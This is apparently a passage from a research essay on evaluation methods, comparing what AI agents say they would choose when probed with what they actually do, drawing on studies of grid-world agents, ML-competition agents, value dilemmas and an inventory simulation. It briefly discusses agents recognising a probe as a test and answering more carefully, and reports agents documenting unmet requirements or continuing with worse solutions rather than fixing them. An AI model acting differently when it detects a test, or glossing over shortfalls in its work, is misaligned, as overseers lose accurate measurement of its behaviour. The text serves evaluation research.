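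**The question prompts extra deliberation.** A copy of the agent that is asked to choose between two directions might write a page comparing them, while a copy that isn't asked launches the next job after one sentence. Okcu, Wang and colleagues measured how a model's choice changes as it reasons in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). Their agent, the small open model gpt-oss-20b, moves one cell at a time through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It reasons before each move, typically for about 1,500 tokens. The researchers cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision and forced the model to choose a move at each.

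During the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 0.35 to the move it eventually made, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four moves. During the final quarter, the average was 0.92. At the last point tested, the forced choice matched the actual move in all 1,276 decisions. How well a forced choice matches behaviour therefore depends on how much reasoning comes before it. The perfect match is less impressive because the model had by then written nearly all of its reasoning and only had to name the move.

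The researchers also tested whether the moves fitted what the model appeared to know. They estimated its beliefs about its position from its internal activations, and the value it placed on each position from the moves it made. They then computed

belief-action gap = expected value of the best move under its beliefs − expected value of the move it made.

The average gap between the model's moves and its beliefs was 0.467 when it had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning probably brought its moves closer to its beliefs, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29% of the moves without reasoning and 45% of the moves after it. The researchers also estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

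An evaluator can record how much the asked and unprompted copies each write before committing to a direction, then limit the asked copies to about as much as the unprompted ones write. The match is only rough, because an unprompted copy may have done its thinking an hour earlier.

The grid experiment also shows a limit of factual freeze probes. The model's preferred move changed 682 times during its reasoning, but the correctness of its answers about its surroundings changed only 14 of those times. In three cases, it moved into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. As Okcu and colleagues point out, a separate question can elicit information that the model didn't use in its decision. If a copy of the bug-report agent correctly reports that a third of the errors have wrong labels, its answer doesn't prove that the agent used that fact.

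**The agent may recognise the question as a test.** A message with lettered options looks like an exam, unlike most of what an agent sees in a research project. An agent that notices this might choose the option that sounds more careful, such as checking the labels, or try harder than usual. None of the experiments described in this section measured whether the models recognised a question as a test, so the size of this effect on forced-choice probes is unknown.

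The evaluator can search the reasoning of the copies that were asked for remarks about being tested, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. The evaluator could also make the question routine by having the scaffold require a short form before every large training job, asking for the planned direction and the main alternative. The question would then not stand out at a decision point. But the form would also make the agent consider an alternative before every job, so the results would apply only to agents that use such a form.

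**The agent can answer a probe without giving up earlier work.** By hour six, it may have written scripts for the larger model and planned its next three jobs. It would have to set that work aside to correct the labels, but not to name them in a probe. A copy of the agent that is asked the question still has the plans in its context, while the summary given to a fresh copy may not mention them.

Earlier reasoning can strongly influence a choice. In another experiment, Okcu and colleagues showed the model the grid from one decision, followed by part of its reasoning from a different decision that had ended in a different move. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that followed from the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on the grid shown. Telling it to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in 5.8% of cases. This suggests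 that a summary that leaves out the agent's reasoning could change its answer, and that telling a copy being questioned to ignore its earlier plans may have little effect. However, the grid agent had no record of its previous moves, so the experiment can't show how hours of invested work affect a choice.

### Persistence with failing approaches

In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared how people and agents change direction during machine-learning competitions. Their data covered seven competitions and included 430 human project histories and runs by two agent systems, Codex and MLEvolve. Both systems used the small model GPT-5.4-mini with a twelve-hour budget. The researchers counted an edit as a *pivot* if it changed the underlying model, the data representation, the training objective or the validation method.

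| | Share of edits that were pivots |
|---|---|
| People | 25% |
| Codex | 9% |
| MLEvolve | 58% |

Codex rarely changed direction, while MLEvolve did so constantly. After MLEvolve changed direction, its scores were as likely to fall as to rise over the next three steps, whereas people's scores rose more often than they fell. In 9% of the versions where this was possible, strong human competitors went back to an approach they had set aside, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they had gone back to. Across all the agent runs, Codex went back once and MLEvolve never did.

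People worked on these competitions for weeks, so the comparison with Codex isn't equal, and a low pivot rate isn't bad judgment in itself. Only running the branches would show whether Codex should have changed direction. Yan and colleagues also gave Codex a short planning prompt based on human practice, and this result is more relevant to a probe. Codex did more of what the prompt named, and its scores improved on some competitions. It could evidently do some of these things when told to, although it seldom did them unprompted.

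The two six-day research runs by Kirgis and colleagues come closer to a comparison between judging and acting. The working agent sent its drafts to a reviewer, a separate copy of the model. The reviewer never accepted a paper, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. It could start copies with a clean context, and often did so for other work, but it rarely used them to try a new approach.

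The same model criticised the project when asked to review it but persisted with it when working on it. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. Rejecting a draft is also easier than choosing a better direction. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have encouraged them to continue.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a similar failure in scientific research tasks. Its researchers read 64 runs by nine agents and found that some agents recognised an unmet requirement but documented the shortfall or went on with a worse solution instead of fixing it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label the reasoning steps in agents' runs across eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence they had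 gathered in 68% of runs, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%. These agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the same study, Ríos-García and colleagues tested what happens when a new agent inherits part of an earlier run. On routine computational tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve results, while steps from a failed run had little effect. On harder tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure, steps from a successful run helped only if they covered nearly the whole solution. The study measured whether the agent succeeded, not which direction it chose, so it doesn't show that inherited work leaves an agent's judgment unchanged.

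Research on people isn't a safe guide to how strongly models persist with a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested models on a game in which people are known to stick with a goal after it is no longer the best one. Most models differed from the human average, so an evaluator has to measure persistence for each agent.

### Stated and contextual choices about values

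Other researchers have compared models' general statements with their choices in particular situations, mostly on questions of values. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, each worded ten ways, then gave them related choices in concrete scenarios. GPT-4.1, for example, agreed that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable. It then chose to have a driverless car swerve into one person to save five, but not into two people.

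For each question, Gu and colleagues measured how far the probability of following a principle moved between the general question and the scenarios. With two options, this equals the total variation distance. It averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives extra weight to choices that were very unlikely according to the general answers. It averaged 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They interpret GPT-4.1's higher divergence as a deeper change in its internal reasoning, but both measures are calculated from the same answers and aren't evidence of what happened inside the model.

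Some of the distance isn't inconsistency, since someone who would sacrifice one person to save five can consistently refuse to sacrifice two. Chance may also contribute. If a model answered at random, with ten answers to the general question and ten in the scenarios, the average distance would be about 0.18.

Gu and colleagues warn against asking both questions in the same session, because a model may make its second answer consistent with its first. They don't measure this effect, but the risk is a good reason to use separate copies for the asked and unprompted groups.

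They also had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions. Mahajan and colleagues studied what such replies do to the comparison. They had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways. One ranking came from abstract questions about which of two values should take priority, and the other from choices between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas. They then correlated the rankings under three formats:

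| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Neutral answers didn't count towards a ranking, so allowing them in the abstract questions removed weak preferences and left the firm ones, which matched the dilemmas better. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models gave so few firm answers that the ranking from the dilemmas meant little. The same model could look consistent or inconsistent depending on the format. Each correlation covers only 16 values, so the figures for individual models are imprecise.

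The researchers also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before it answered the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and for Claude models it made the match worse.

The result about format probably applies to research agents too. If the copies that are asked to choose can answer "no preference", their remaining answers will tend to match the unprompted runs better, because the close calls are left out. But an unprompted agent can't abstain, since it always does something next. The evaluator should therefore report the match both with and without the forks where the copies that were asked had no preference.

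The size of the gap doesn't carry over to research agents. No agent acted in either study, since even the "revealed" preferences were answers to written questions. Questions about values also have no branch value that would make one answer better than another. The grid experiment recorded actions and had known best moves, but each move took one step and the agent could see the whole grid.

### Diagnosis and action over 26 weeks

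*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) followed agents through a longer series of decisions. The agent manages an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, affect its costs, but the agent sees only unreliable signs of these conditions. Every weekly order must include a written rationale, so explaining the decision is a routine part of the work. Four models each played 50 scenarios.

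All four named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week of their start. Their costs differed far more. On a scale where 0 is a simple rule that ignores every sign and 1 is a reference program that works out the hidden conditions from the same signs, the average scores were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.23 |

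Two models therefore diagnosed the situation about as well as the others but still did worse than a rule that didn't take it into account. During long disruptions, each model ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks when it had correctly identified a problem. Deb and Krishnan acknowledge that this range overstates the failure to act. Severe problems are easier to notice and harder to overcome, and a stockout may result from an order placed weeks earlier.

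An agent can also identify a problem correctly and still choose the wrong response. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 had correctly diagnosed congestion at the port and had been out of stock for two weeks. It wrote that 104 units were already on the way and that ordering more would be excessive, then ordered nothing, even though those units were stuck behind the congestion. Its action matched its written plan, so a forced-choice probe would probably have produced the same mistake.

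GPT-5.4 is a better candidate for a real mismatch. In 63% of the scenarios with quality failures, it never ordered an inspection, although it mentioned the failures in its rationales. It may have decided that inspections were a waste of money, or it may never have considered them. Asking copies of the agent during those weeks whether to inspect the next batch would help show which.

This comparison would be simple to add to *STOCKTAKE*, but no published study seems to have made it for a research agent hours into a project. It is therefore unknown how closely such agents' answers at a pause match what they do.

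### Why a mismatch can be useful

A mismatch between an agent's answers and its actions makes the answers less useful for predicting behaviour, but it can help someone who wants to improve the agent. An agent that chooses well when asked but badly when working can compare directions, but it may not notice that a decision is due, or it may stick too closely to its plan. A scheduled review might be enough to help it. An agent that chooses badly in both situations needs better judgment, or a person to make the choice.

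The evaluator can test the first remedy with a fifth group of copies, which answer the question and then continue the run. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a related design for written reasoning. It completes a partial chain of reasoning many times, with and without an inserted question and answer, and compares the final results. A stronger "teacher" model supplies the answer, so the comparison measures the effect of getting help as well as the effect of asking.

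Suppose that 60 of 100 copies of the bug-report agent say they would correct the labels, and 54 of those 60 do so, while the other 46 copies train the larger model. Asking then raises the share that corrects labels from 30% to 54%, and the expected accuracy from 78.9% to 79.6%. If only 33 of the 60 follow their answer, asking makes almost no difference. The agent's problem would then be failing to carry out its choice, which more questions wouldn't solve.

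A clear mismatch can have several explanations. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that the gap between knowing and doing was the largest source of error for every strong system it tested. Depending on the system and the situation, the gap arose because the agent failed to combine facts it knew, was distracted by irrelevant cues, or chose its next sub-goal poorly. A reminder to stop and choose might help with poor sub-goal choices but not with the other two problems.

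An agent might also act better than it answers. It might habitually check its data whenever accuracy stalls, yet pick the larger model when a question presents the two options as equals. An evaluator who had only its answers would underrate it. Before blaming the agent for either kind of mismatch, the evaluator should also rule out position bias, which affects only the copies that answer a question.
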